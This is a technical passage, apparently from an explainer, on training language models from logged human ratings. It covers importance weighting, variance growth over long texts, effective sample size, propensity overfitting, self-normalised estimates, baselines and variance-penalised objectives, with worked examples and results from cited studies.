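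Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, nevertheless trained translation systems on such logs. They start from the deterministic propensity matching objective:

(1/n) × Σ ri × π(yi | xi)

Setting every propensity to 1 in the IPS estimate gives the same objective, apart from a constant factor, as CPO gives for a corpus with known propensities of 1/n. *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler, 2017) proves that a model can maximise this objective by giving every logged output a probability of 1, including those with low ratings. The paper's experiments used modified versions of the objective.

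The experiments simulated user feedback. A German–English system trained on parliamentary proceedings, news and web text translated 122,000 sentences from TED talks, and a French–English system trained on parliamentary proceedings translated 30,000 news sentences. The researchers logged only the top translation of each sentence and used its BLEU score as the rating. BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. The table shows how many points, on a 100-point scale, each method added to the original system's BLEU score on test data.

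| Training method | TED talks | News |
|---|---|---|
| Matching objective divided by the model's average probability for the logged outputs | +0.67 | +0.94 |
| The same with a reward model | +1.41 | +1.05 |
| The same with a rescaled reward model | +2.02 | +1.13 |
| Tuning on the reference translations | +2.82 | +2.81 |

The best method achieved 72% of the gain from reference translations on TED talks and 40% on news. Lawrence and colleagues also repeated the experiment with randomly sampled translations and their true propensities. The gains on TED talks were 0.58, 2.04 and 2.09, and only the 2.04 gain differed significantly from its counterpart in the table. They conclude from these results that logging only the top output is acceptable.

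They suggest that variation in the inputs provides some of the exploration. The same German word leads to different English words in different sentences, so the log as a whole contains ratings for many alternatives even though each sentence has only one translation. This argument assumes that ratings for one sentence are informative about others, so it is consistent with the impossibility result. The reward model relies on the same assumption, because it predicts ratings for translations that are not in the log. Adding the reward model produced most of the improvement on TED talks.

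The assumption was easy to satisfy in this experiment. The TED system combined 12 features of a translation, so training adjusted only 12 parameters, and a rating for one sentence changed how the system translated all the others. A language model has billions of parameters and can learn to repeat a single logged text without changing much else. The experiment's simulated ratings also lacked the noise of human ones. However, Kreutzer and colleagues cite some evidence from real feedback, a 2018 study in which a related method learned from human feedback on deterministic logs for a system that turns questions into database queries.

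### Readers who choose what they read

Even exact propensities are not enough if people choose the texts they rate. In the earlier example, half the population would rate a comment 1 and the other half 0. If the people who would rate it 1 read it with probability 0.8 and everyone else with probability 0.2, the logged ratings average 0.8 instead of 0.5.

If the log records which group each reader belongs to, the developer can correct this by weighting each rating by one over that group's probability of reading the comment. Each rating from the first group then counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, and each rating from the second group counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. Readers from the first group make up 40% of the population and readers from the second make up 10%, so after weighting each group contributes half and the average is 0.5 again.

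The correction requires the log to contain every characteristic that affects both what people read and how they rate it. Lin and colleagues note that developers rarely know all of these, particularly for text. Every group must also have some chance of reading every text that the new model can write. If only people who like hateful comments read them, the log contains no ratings of those comments from anyone else, and weighting cannot replace the missing ratings.

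Chatbot users influence which replies they rate, because they write the prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions, receive replies full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. This alone does not bias the IPS estimate for the same mix of users and prompts, as long as the system chooses replies based only on the logged prompt and chance. Bias arises if the system also used information about the user that is missing from the log, or if the developer assumes other people would rate the replies the same way.

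A reward model can easily make this second mistake. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three kinds of reward model on comparisons from two simulated groups of raters, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. When each group had judged only replies to its own type of prompt, all three correctly predicted fewer than 55% of its preferences for the other type, where guessing would get 50%. The models had each rater's objective as an input, so the confounder was measured, but the data had no overlap. Accuracy improved as each group judged more replies to the other group's type of prompt in the training data.

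## How fast does the variance grow when each action is a whole text?

If the assumptions about propensities, overlap and random assignment hold, the mean squared error of the IPS estimate is simply its variance.

### Two sources of variance

Write Y for the rating in one log entry. The estimate is the average of n independent products w(y) × Y, so its variance is the variance of one product divided by n. Lin and colleagues split this variance into two parts:

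Var(V̂) = (1/n) × E[w(y)² × Var(Y | y)] + (1/n) × Var(w(y) × r(y)), with y drawn from π0

Here Var(Y | y) is the variance of the ratings that different readers give the same text. The first part comes from disagreement between readers. The second comes from differences between texts and remains even if all readers agree.

All readers agree in the three-reply example, so the second part accounts for the whole variance of 5.36 given earlier (0.80 × 0.125² + 0.15 × 0.80² + 0.05 × 10.8² − 0.76²). Almost all of it comes from reply C. With 100 ratings, the standard error (the square root of the estimate's variance) is √(5.36/100) = 0.23.

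Suppose each rating in the example is the share of readers who press thumbs up. Readers can then disagree about a text, which makes the first part of the variance 0.72. Having ten people rate each logged text would reduce that part to 0.07, but the standard error would only fall from 0.25 to 0.23, because the other part stays at 5.36. Once the weights are very unequal, a developer with money for more ratings should spend it on new texts rather than on more readers for the same ones.

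### Effective sample size

The weights cause most of this variance, so it helps to measure their spread separately. In the example, the mean squared weight is

E[w²] = 0.80 × 0.25² + 0.15 × 1.33² + 0.05 × 12² = 7.52

The average weight is 1, so the variance of the weights is 7.52 − 1 = 6.52. This variance is the χ² divergence of the target policy from the logging policy. If every text had a rating of 1, the variance of the IPS estimate would be χ²/n.

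The effective sample size turns this spread into a number of ratings:

effective sample size = (w1 + … + wn)² / (w1² + … + wn²)

The effective sample size equals n if all the weights are equal and is close to 1 if one weight dominates. For a long log it is about n/E[w²], which is 13% of the log in the example.

This measure overstates the precision of the IPS estimate. It applies to averages whose weights have been rescaled to add up to 1, whereas the total weight in an IPS estimate also varies from log to log. The average of thirteen fresh ratings of the target policy's own replies would have a standard error of about 0.05. The IPS estimate from 100 logged ratings has a standard error of 0.23, which is larger than the 0.17 for a single fresh rating.

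### From one token to a whole text

The weight of a text is the product of its token-level ratios:

w(y) = ρ1 × ρ2 × … × ρT, where ρt = π(yt | earlier tokens)/π0(yt | earlier tokens)

Each ratio averages 1 over tokens from the logging policy, for the same reason that the weights do. Its mean square is therefore 1 + χ², where χ² is now the variance of that token's ratio. If the ratios are independent, the mean square of the product is the product of the mean squares. With the same χ² at all T tokens,

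E[w²] = (1 + χ²)^T

Suppose the old system chooses between two equally likely tokens at every step, and training makes one of them more likely.

| New probability of the favoured token | χ² per token | E[w²] for 200 tokens | E[w²] for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.0004 | 1.08 | 1.5 |
| 0.55 | 0.01 | 7.3 | 21,000 |
| 0.612 | 0.05 | 17,000 | about 10^21 |

Raising the probability of a favoured token from 0.50 to 0.55 at each of 200 positions makes the weights about as unequal as in the three-reply example. Raising it to 0.612 instead reduces the effective sample size of a log of 17,000 ratings to about 1. A typical logged text has 100 favoured tokens and 100 others, so its weight is then 0.006. About one text in 350 has at least 120 favoured tokens and a weight above 50. The average weight is still 1, but a few texts account for nearly all of the total.

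*VESPO* (2026), which concerns training on replies from an earlier version of a model, states that the variance of the whole-text weight grows exponentially with length, making plain importance sampling impractical. In *The Cost of Mismatch*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) prove that if the mean squared ratio of the next token is at most ρ, whatever the earlier tokens were, then the mean squared weight of a text of T tokens is at most ρ^T. The bound follows from averaging over the last token, which contributes a factor of at most ρ, and repeating the step back to the first token.

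The result is an upper bound, so exponential growth is possible but not proven. The same argument gives an exponential lower bound if the mean squared ratio is at least some constant greater than 1 after every possible history. But if training changes only the first token's probabilities, the weight equals the first token's ratio, so its variance doesn't grow with the text's length. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids part of the growth by leaving later tokens' ratios out of each token's weight.

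### How many ratings are enough?

A developer may need fewer ratings than the variance implies. A text with a very large weight may dominate E[w²] even if the target policy hardly ever writes it. Such a text will almost certainly be missing from the log, but its absence has little effect on the estimate.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, show that the KL divergence often gives a better answer. Let L be the KL divergence of the target policy from the logging policy, which is the average of log w over texts from the target policy. For ratings between 0 and 1, their theorem has two halves:

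- With n = e^(L+t) ratings, the average absolute error is at most e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log w > L + t/2).
- With n = e^(L−t) ratings, if every text has a rating of 1, the chance that the estimate exceeds 0.5 is at most e^(−t/2) + 2P(log w ≤ L − t/2).

P is the probability when the text is drawn from the target policy, and t is any non-negative number. If log w is usually close to its average L, both probabilities are small, and about e^L ratings are necessary and sufficient. Long texts can plausibly meet this condition because log w is a sum over many tokens. If the tokens are roughly independent, L grows in proportion to the length, but the spread of log w grows only with the square root of the length.

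A typical text from the new model has a weight of about e^L, so the old system writes texts like it about e^L times less often than the new model does. Until the log has about e^L entries, it probably contains no such text, so the estimate leaves out most of what the new model writes.

A divergence of 10 nats therefore requires about 22,000 ratings, and 20 nats requires about 485 million. Ten times as many ratings allow only 2.3 more nats. A log with 148,000 ratings, the size of the eBay data, is enough for about 12 nats, or 0.06 nats per token in a 200-token text.

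One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples is equivalent to 100 coin flips, with a probability of heads of 0.5 under the sampling distribution and 0.7 under the target. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, so the theorem suggests about 3,700 samples, whereas a calculation from the variance suggests 2.8 million. The theorem is only approximate at this size, because one standard deviation of log w is 3.9, or a factor of about 50 in either direction.

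*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) uses the fact that e^KL is never larger than the mean squared weight, so the KL criterion never requires a larger sample. In the row of the table where the favoured token has probability 0.612, the divergence over 200 tokens is about 5 nats, which suggests roughly 150 ratings instead of 17,000. The paper also proves that some averages need a sample size of about χ², but the proof concerns quantities that can be as large as the weights themselves. Human ratings have a maximum, so e^KL is more relevant to them.

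### How far training moves a model

When training starts from an exact copy of the logging policy, all the weights equal 1, the KL divergence is zero, and the effective sample size is the whole log. Each update changes the token probabilities, and these small changes add up in log w across the tokens of a text, so the weights spread out as training continues. If training starts from a different model, the weights are unequal from the first step.

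The importance weights in Lin and colleagues' runs probably could not vary much, because the runs made three passes through the data using low-rank adaptation, which updates only a tiny fraction of a model's parameters. The researchers expected relatively small changes in performance for the same reason. But each update used only four texts, so its effective sample size could never exceed 4.

Recent reinforcement-learning experiments give some idea of how far models move, although they used maths problems with automatic grading and not human ratings. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports KL divergences from the starting model for language models that reuse the same layers several times. The KL divergence of a whole reply is the sum of its tokens' divergences, averaged over replies from the new model. If the reported figures are averages per token, as is common in training logs, they imply the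 following for a 200-token reply:

| Run | Reported KL | KL for 200 tokens | Ratings needed, e^KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths, first 20 updates | 0.013 | 2.6 | 13 |
| Grade-school maths, last 20 updates | 0.084 | 16.8 | 20 million |
| Competition maths | 0.003 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Runs with a low learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.04 | 1 |

If the figures are totals for whole replies, even the largest corresponds to only 1.09 ratings, and the weights would be harmless.

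The grade-school run was the successful one. *Closing the Loop* treats a KL divergence that stays tiny as an early sign that a run will probably not improve the model. This is awkward for importance weighting, because the weights vary least when the model has hardly learned anything.

Some of the movement is avoidable, though. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on maths problems with a KL penalty. With a stronger penalty, the model reached the same reward at a lower whole-reply divergence. The paper calls such runs low-KL but notes that the model may move much further in long reinforcement-learning runs.

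The changes are also concentrated in a few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the next-token probabilities of a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. On competition problems, the probabilities barely changed at more than 83% of token positions with one training recipe, and at more than 98% with a more conservative one. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions. The changes from reinforcement learning were largest on average near the start of a reply. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found a similar pattern, with KL divergence dropping sharply after the opening tokens.

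The variance can therefore be smaller than a text's length suggests, but a few large changes in token probabilities are enough to make it large. Raising a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.85 gives a χ² of roughly 0.5. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token reply each have a χ² of 0.5, the mean squared weight is 1.5^20, or about 3,300.

### Underflow and overflow

Long texts also cause a numerical problem. A 50-token comment can have a probability of 10^−50, but the smallest positive number in the common 32-bit floating-point format is about 10^−45. The computer therefore rounds the probability to zero, which is called underflow. If this happens for both policies, the weight becomes 0/0.

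The usual solution is to add up the log-probabilities of the tokens under each policy, subtract one total from the other, and exponentiate only the difference. This gives the same weight, so it adds no bias. But if the difference is above about 88, the result overflows the number format. Subtracting one fixed constant from all the log-weights avoids this and only rescales the objective. Choosing a new constant for each batch, however, changes how much the batches count relative to each other.

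Lin and colleagues stabilised their reported rewards to prevent underflow and overflow. Such stabilisation keeps the numbers within the range a computer can represent but does not make the weights more equal. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) cites both numerical range and variance as reasons the gradient of the whole-reply objective is usually unusable.

### Slowing down when the sample shrinks

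*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the effective sample size to control training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model cannot update until the slowest replies are finished. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by learning from replies written by earlier versions of the model, several updates old, so it needs importance weights.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on competition maths with replies up to 10 updates old. They computed whole-reply weights and capped them at 8. The effective sample size, as a share of the batch, declined and then collapsed. After that, the KL divergence between the current model and the older versions shot up, and accuracy dropped sharply. Because the effective sample size fell first, it can serve as a warning.

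Their method, Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO), multiplies the learning rate by

√(effective share of the batch / effective share when the replies are fresh)

This adapts a common rule of thumb that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. If only 4% of a batch is effective, the learning rate falls to a fifth of its value for fresh replies, where 100% is effective. VCPO still caps the weights in the update but uses the uncapped ones to compute the effective sample size.

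VCPO also subtracts a baseline from every reward. When the importance weights are exact, subtracting a constant leaves the expected gradient unchanged but can reduce the variance of the gradient estimate. The constant that minimizes this variance is an average of the rewards, with each reply weighted by its squared importance weight times the squared length of its gradient vector, so the replies that could distort the update most have the most influence on the baseline.

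| Task | Oldest replies, in updates | Accuracy before training | Accuracy with fresh replies | Accuracy with VCPO | GPU hours, fresh replies | GPU hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles | 10 | 1.6% | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| Competition maths | 10 | 40.2% | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| Exam maths with tools | 2 | 5.3% | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

Training stayed stable even with replies up to 128 updates old. A fixed learning rate ten times lower also made training more stable, but the model learned more slowly and was less accurate. A KL penalty in the reward did not prevent the collapse.

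Even fresh replies did not always have equal weights. Their effective share was only 0.55 in the task with tools, where replies could have up to 12,288 tokens. Huang and colleagues attribute such shortfalls partly to small differences between the software that generates replies and the software that trains the model. For replies of the maximum length, a χ² of about 0.00005 per token, or a typical error of 0.7% in each token's ratio, is enough to produce this share.

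The rule would help less with a fixed log of human ratings. Asynchronous training keeps receiving newer replies, so its effective sample size can recover. With a fixed log, the rule would slow training as the model moved away from the logging policy, but would not make the estimate more accurate.

### When the log hides its own variance

Developers have to estimate the variance and the effective sample size from the log itself, and a log can lack exactly the texts with the largest weights. Compare two logs of 20 entries from the three-reply example:

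| | 16 As, 3 Bs, 1 C | 17 As, 3 Bs |
|---|---|---|
| IPS estimate (true value 0.76) | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Standard error estimated from the log | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Effective sample size | 2.7 | 10.6 |
| Largest weight as a share of the total | 0.60 | 0.16 |

The log without a C gives a much worse estimate, but its standard error and effective sample size look much better. Chatterjee and Diaconis found the same problem in the coin-flip example, where the estimated standard error was often misleadingly small. They also prove that, however far apart the two distributions are, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably be below any given tolerance. Their bound on this sample size is extremely large, so the result is theoretical.

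They suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and trusting the estimate only if this average is below a threshold such as 0.01. Both logs in the table correctly fail this test.

But a counterexample from the same paper shows that the test can also miss a problem. Suppose the logging policy picks uniformly from a million texts, while the target policy writes one of them half the time and otherwise picks uniformly. A log of 1,000 entries has a 99.9% chance of not containing that text. If it doesn't, every weight is 0.5, so the effective sample size is 1,000 and the largest weight is only 0.1% of the total, even though the log has no rating for half of what the target policy writes. The average weight does reveal the problem, because 0.5 is far below 1.

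## Why can maximising an unbiased estimate produce a bad model?

The IPS estimate is unbiased for a policy that the developer chose before looking at the log. But training compares many policies on the same log and keeps the one with the highest estimate, which is often highest partly because its error happens to be large and positive.

Suppose 1,000 candidate models all have a value of 0.5, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the 1,000 is typically about 0.82. A developer who trusts it will be disappointed, because people will still rate the model's texts 0.5. In general,

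E[max V̂(π)] ≥ max E[V̂(π)] = max V(π)

because in every log the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the policy that is truly best.

If the models differ in value, the developer can also choose a worse one. IPS makes this more likely because its errors are largest for policies far from the logging policy, so a long search often selects a distant policy whose value IPS overestimated by chance.

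### Propensity overfitting

Overfitting also happens in ordinary supervised learning, but there the estimate stays within the range of possible scores. The IPS estimate can leave that range, as an example in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) shows. There are k inputs and k possible outputs. For each input, one output has a rating of 2 and all the others have a rating of 1. The logging policy picks outputs uniformly at random, so every propensity is 1/k. If no input occurs twice in the log, a policy that repeats the logged outputs has a weight of k on every entry, so its estimate is at least k. With k = 1,000, the estimate is at least 1,000, although no policy has a true value above 2.

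They call this propensity overfitting. The model has learned which outputs the logging policy happened to produce, and the ratings hardly matter.

Lawrence and colleagues prove for IPS in general that, if all ratings are positive, the estimate is highest when the model gives every logged output a probability of 1, including the bad ones. Lowering the model's probability for one logged output from 1 to p shrinks that output's term in the IPS sum from ri/π0 to p × ri/π0 and leaves the other terms the same. If each prompt has one logged reply with a propensity of 0.5 and a rating of 0.2, the maximum is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, twice as high as any rating in the log.

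An inflated estimate is harmful only if it makes the ranking of the models wrong, which can happen. Suppose every prompt has two possible replies, which readers rate 0.8 and 0.2, and the logging policy picks each with probability 0.5. In a long log where every prompt occurs once, about half the entries contain the better reply.

| Model | IPS estimate | Average weight | True value on these prompts |
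|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always writes the better reply | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Repeats every logged reply | 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 |

Training that fully maximises the estimate arrives at the last model, which is no better than the system that produced the log.

The theorem assumes that the model can treat each prompt separately. If a prompt recurs with different replies, their probabilities cannot all be 1. In logs without prompts, such as those of Lin and colleagues, all the texts share a total probability of 1, and the model that maximises the estimate is different but no better. The estimate is then a weighted sum of the texts' probabilities, so it is highest when the model puts all its probability on the text with the largest ratio of rating to propensity. Propensities vary by many more orders of magnitude than ratings do. For example, a text with a rating of 0.1 and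 a propensity of 10^−50 has a larger ratio than one with a rating of 1 and a propensity of 10^−40. The text with the largest ratio will usually be long or strange, even if its rating is low.

Real training runs stop well before such a maximum, which helps. In the two-reply example, gradient steps starting from the logging policy at first raise the scores of the better logged replies four times as fast as those of the worse ones, so the model improves before it deteriorates. Kreutzer and colleagues recommend tuning the learning rate and stopping early. The developer can choose when to stop by computing the estimate on held-out log entries, although comparing many models on those entries brings back some of the selection error.

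### Adding a constant to the ratings

Whether a five-star scale runs from 1 to 5 or from −2 to 2 should make no difference to training. Adding a constant c to every rating raises the value of every policy by c, so the best policy remains the best. But it changes the IPS estimate by c times the average weight in the log:

(1/n) × Σ wi × (ri + c) = V̂(π) + c × (1/n) × Σ wi

The average weight is 1 for a fixed policy over many logs, but in any one log a model can raise or lower it. Training raises it if c is large and positive, by repeating the logged texts, and lowers it if c is large and negative, by avoiding them. The two-reply example shows both effects:

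| Subtracted from every rating | New ratings | Model with the highest estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 and 0.2 | Repeats every logged reply | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 and −0.3 | Always writes the better reply | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.2 and −0.8 | Avoids every logged reply | 0.5 |

In their paper on counterfactual risk minimisation, Swaminathan and Joachims advise shifting the ratings so that the worst possible rating is 0, which steers the model away from outputs missing from the log. This rules out the third model but selects the first. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest subtracting the average rating, which is 0.5 here. Doing so gives the best model.

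### Dividing by the average weight

The self-normalised estimate removes the dependence on the constant:

V̂SN(π) = (w1r1 + … + wnrn) / (w1 + … + wn)

This is the Hájek estimator from the discussion of propensities. Swaminathan and Joachims proposed it as a training objective. It is a weighted average of the logged ratings, so it always stays within their range, and adding c to every rating changes the estimate by exactly c. In the two-reply example, the estimate for the model that repeats every logged reply drops from 1.0 to its true value of 0.5, while the estimate for the best model stays at 0.8.

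The estimate now has a small bias, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. When both are divided by n, the top of the fraction converges to V(π) as the log grows and the bottom converges to 1, so the estimate converges to V(π). The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For the three replies A, B and C, it is roughly −0.95/n in a long log, or about −0.001 with 1,000 ratings. The variance is much lower than before, falling from 5.36/n to about 0.15/n.

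Self-normalisation would help less with long texts. If one text has nearly all the weight, the self-normalised estimate is almost equal to that text's rating. The estimate looks reasonable because it lies between 0 and 1, but it may reflect only one reader's opinion.

The new objective also has a bad maximum. A weighted average of ratings can't exceed the highest rating in the log, and it equals that rating only if all the weight is on entries with that rating. Lawrence and colleagues conclude that a model maximises the estimate by giving some probability to at least one top-rated output and none to any logged output with a lower rating. If one logged reply has a rating of 1 and a thousand others have 0.99, the model can reach the maximum by giving the first reply some probability and never writing the others.

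Maximising the estimate also doesn't determine what the model writes in place of the logged replies it avoids. With 1,000 prompts from the two-reply example, the log might contain the better reply to 500 and the worse reply to the other 500. A model that avoids every logged reply except one of the better ones has a self-normalised estimate of 0.8, the same as the best model, but its true value is about 0.50 because it writes the worse reply to 499 prompts. The problem shows in the average weight, which is 0.002 instead of 1. Early stopping helps here too. Lawrence and colleagues favour adding a reward model, which can also score replies missing from the log.

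### From a ratio to a baseline

Subtracting a baseline β from the ratings can do the same job as dividing:

V̂β(π) = β + (1/n) × Σ wi × (ri − β)

For a fixed policy and a fixed β this is unbiased, because the average weight is 1 over repeated logs. Jeunen (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, proves that in long logs the self-normalised estimate is about as accurate as this formula with β = V(π). The mean squared errors differ only by an amount of order 1/n². But V(π) is usually not the best baseline. The variance is lowest at

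β* = Cov(w, w × r) / Var(w)

With the three replies, β* is about 0.91, close to the rating of reply C, whose large weight causes most of the variance. Using β* reduces the variance to about 0.012/n, from about 0.15/n with self-normalisation. The developer has to estimate β* from the log, which reintroduces a bias of order 1/n unless they use separate parts of the log for β* and for the final estimate. Jeunen still considers self-normalisation a convenient default for very small samples. The proof assumes an upper limit on the weights and covers the evaluation of a given policy, so it does not show which baseline is best for training.

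Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018), in *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback*, arrived at a baseline while solving a practical problem. Neural networks learn from small random batches, so the average of the batch gradients has to equal the gradient for the whole log. This holds for IPS, which is a plain average, but not for a ratio. In a batch of one text, the weight cancels, so the ratio equals the text's rating whatever the model does, and the gradient is zero. Joachims and colleagues prove that no formula based on one entry at a time can give the right gradient on average, because the effect of each entry depends on all the others.

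Their method, BanditNet, gets around this. If the developer knew the average weight S of the model with the highest self-normalised estimate, the denominator would be fixed, and it would be enough to maximise the numerator among models with that average weight. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to introduce a multiplier λ, which gives

(1/n) × Σ wi × (ri − λ) + λ × S

For a fixed λ, the last term is constant, so the rest is ordinary IPS with λ subtracted from every rating. The developer trains one model for each of several values of λ, computes each model's self-normalised estimate on the whole log, and keeps the model with the highest estimate.

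Joachims and colleagues tested BanditNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The logging policy mislabelled about 49% of the training images, and the log recorded only whether the policy's guess for each image was right. As the log grew, BanditNet's error rate on test images fell from 13% to 8.2%, matching the error rate of the same network trained on 50,000 correct labels.

With right guesses rated 1 and wrong guesses rated 0, baselines between 0 and 0.2 worked well. A baseline of 1 produced a classifier worse than the logging policy. The model's own average rating, a common baseline in reinforcement learning, was around 0.9, far outside the good range. A baseline of 0 is plain IPS, so the problem described by the first degeneracy theorem evidently did no harm here. Wrong guesses drop out of the objective because their rating is 0, and each image has only one right label,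 which should get a probability of 1. Star ratings of text are different because most mediocre replies have positive ratings.

### One-step-late reweighting and human feedback

Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, handle batches by computing the denominator less often. Their system always logs its top output, so they use the model's probabilities without propensities. For a batch of m entries from a log of n, the objective is

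[(1/m) × Σ ri × π(yi | xi), over the batch] / [(1/n) × Σ π′(yj | xj), over the whole log]

where π′ is an earlier version of the model, hence the name one-step-late reweighting. The developer recomputes the denominator from time to time.

This is a weaker remedy than true self-normalisation. Between updates the denominator is constant, so it changes the size of the gradient but not its direction. Every output with a positive rating therefore still becomes more likely. Lawrence and Riezler acknowledge that the method loses its formal justification, and they rely on experiments instead.

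Their system turns questions such as "How many hotels are there in Paris?" into queries for OpenStreetMap, a public geographical database. Few people can write such queries, and checking an answer by counting 951 hotels is impractical. The researchers instead converted each query into simple statements, for instance about the town or the type of place, which people marked as right or wrong. Nine people judged 995 queries, taking an average of 16.4 seconds per query, and found 531 entirely correct. Each judgement was applied to the corresponding tokens of the query, so the system could learn from the correct parts of a wrong query.

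The original system, trained on 2,000 correct queries, had an F1 score of 57.45 out of 100. F1 combines how many questions the system answers and how many of its answers are right. The table shows the gains over the original score with the human judgements and with simulated judgements of 22,765 queries.

| Training method | Human feedback | Simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on the entirely correct queries | +0.34 | +5.77 |
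| Whole-query ratings | +0.59 | +4.35 |
| Whole-query ratings, one-step-late | +0.56 | +5.46 |
| Token ratings | +0.66 | +6.40 |
| Token ratings, one-step-late | +0.99 | +6.96 |

With human feedback, reweighting made no difference when training used whole-query ratings and added 0.33 points when it used token ratings. Reweighting helped more in the larger simulation, but only if the researchers kept updating the denominator. Computing it once at the start gave no improvement, and four updates per pass through the data worked best.

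The last method was significantly better than supervised training in both experiments, so logged human feedback can improve a neural system that generates sequences. But this result is weak evidence for importance weighting, because the token-rating objective multiplies ratings by log-probabilities, which makes it closer to rating-weighted imitation than to an IPS estimate.

### Penalising the variance

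Counterfactual risk minimisation deals with the selection problem directly. If two models have the same estimate but one estimate is much less certain, the developer should prefer the model with the more certain one. Swaminathan and Joachims derive a lower bound on the value that holds for all the candidate policies at once. For ratings between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − γ,

V(π) ≥ V̂M(π) − √(18 × s² × Q/n) − 15 × M × Q/(n − 1)

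V̂M is the IPS estimate with the weights clipped at M, and s² is the variance of the weighted ratings in the log. Q is log(10N/γ), where N measures how many distinguishable policies the developer can choose from. This is an empirical Bernstein bound, so its main term depends on the variance observed in the log. Simpler bounds use the largest variance that the cap M allows.

As a guarantee the bound is loose. With 10,000 ratings, M = 100 and Q = 10, which corresponds to only about 110 policies at γ = 0.05, the last term is already 1.5, more than the whole range of the ratings. Its use is to suggest an objective, which Xie, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning from Logged Bandit Feedback*, write as

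V̂M(π) − λ × √(s²/n)

The developer uses held-out data to choose the strength λ. The POEM (Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models) algorithm maximises this objective for policies that score each output with a linear formula and exponentiate the scores to get probabilities.

Swaminathan and Joachims tested POEM on four datasets in which each item can have several labels. A classifier trained on 5% of the data produced the log, and the only feedback was how many labels it got wrong. POEM beat clipped IPS on all four datasets. Wrong labels per item fell from 2.81 to 2.20 on the TMC dataset, but only from 0.921 to 0.918 on LYRL.

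Their follow-up paper combined the variance penalty with the self-normalised estimate and also tested what happens when the ratings shift. The table gives the number of wrong labels per item on test data, so lower is better.

| Method | Scene (6 labels) | Yeast (14) | TMC (22) | LYRL (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1.51 | 5.58 | 3.44 | 1.46 |
| POEM, positive ratings | 1.20 | 4.52 | 2.15 | 0.91 |
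| POEM, negative ratings | 2.06 | 5.44 | 17.31 | 2.40 |
| Self-normalised, no penalty | 1.07 | 3.91 | 3.61 | 0.81 |
| Self-normalised with penalty, positive ratings | 1.05 | 3.88 | 2.07 | 0.80 |
| Supervised training on all labels | 0.66 | 2.83 | 1.19 | 0.22 |

With negative ratings, POEM learned to give the logged outputs almost no probability. On TMC its average importance weight was 0.000, and it got 17 of 22 labels wrong, which is worse than guessing. With positive ratings the average weight was 2.80. The self-normalised version's average weight stayed at about 0.94, and its error rate was nearly the same in both cases.

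The penalty alone failed because a model can also lower the variance estimate without giving better replies. In the two-reply example, the weighted ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 for the best model but only 0.6 for the model that repeats every logged reply. The repeating model already had the higher estimate, so the penalty widens its lead. A model that gives every logged reply zero probability has an estimated variance of zero. Self-normalisation therefore did more than the penalty on three of the datasets, while on TMC the penalty was essential. Even TMC has only about four million possible outputs, far fewer than a language model has for a single sentence.

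### Pessimism and staying close to the logging policy

Later researchers call this approach pessimism, and a short argument explains its appeal. Suppose the estimate of every policy is within f(π) of its true value, and the developer picks the policy π̂ with the highest V̂(π) − f(π). If π* is the best policy, then

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − f(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*) − f(π*) ≥ V(π*) − 2 × f(π*)

The loss from choosing π̂ is at most 2f(π*), twice the margin of error at the best policy, so large margins of error at other policies don't loosen the bound. But if the best policy produces texts that the logging policy almost never produced, f(π*) is large and the bound is too loose to be useful.

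The margins have to hold for all policies at the same time. Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning* that some researchers had used margins valid only for one policy fixed in advance, which repeats the original mistake. Aouali and colleagues class POEM as a heuristic because its objective drops the term N from the bound.

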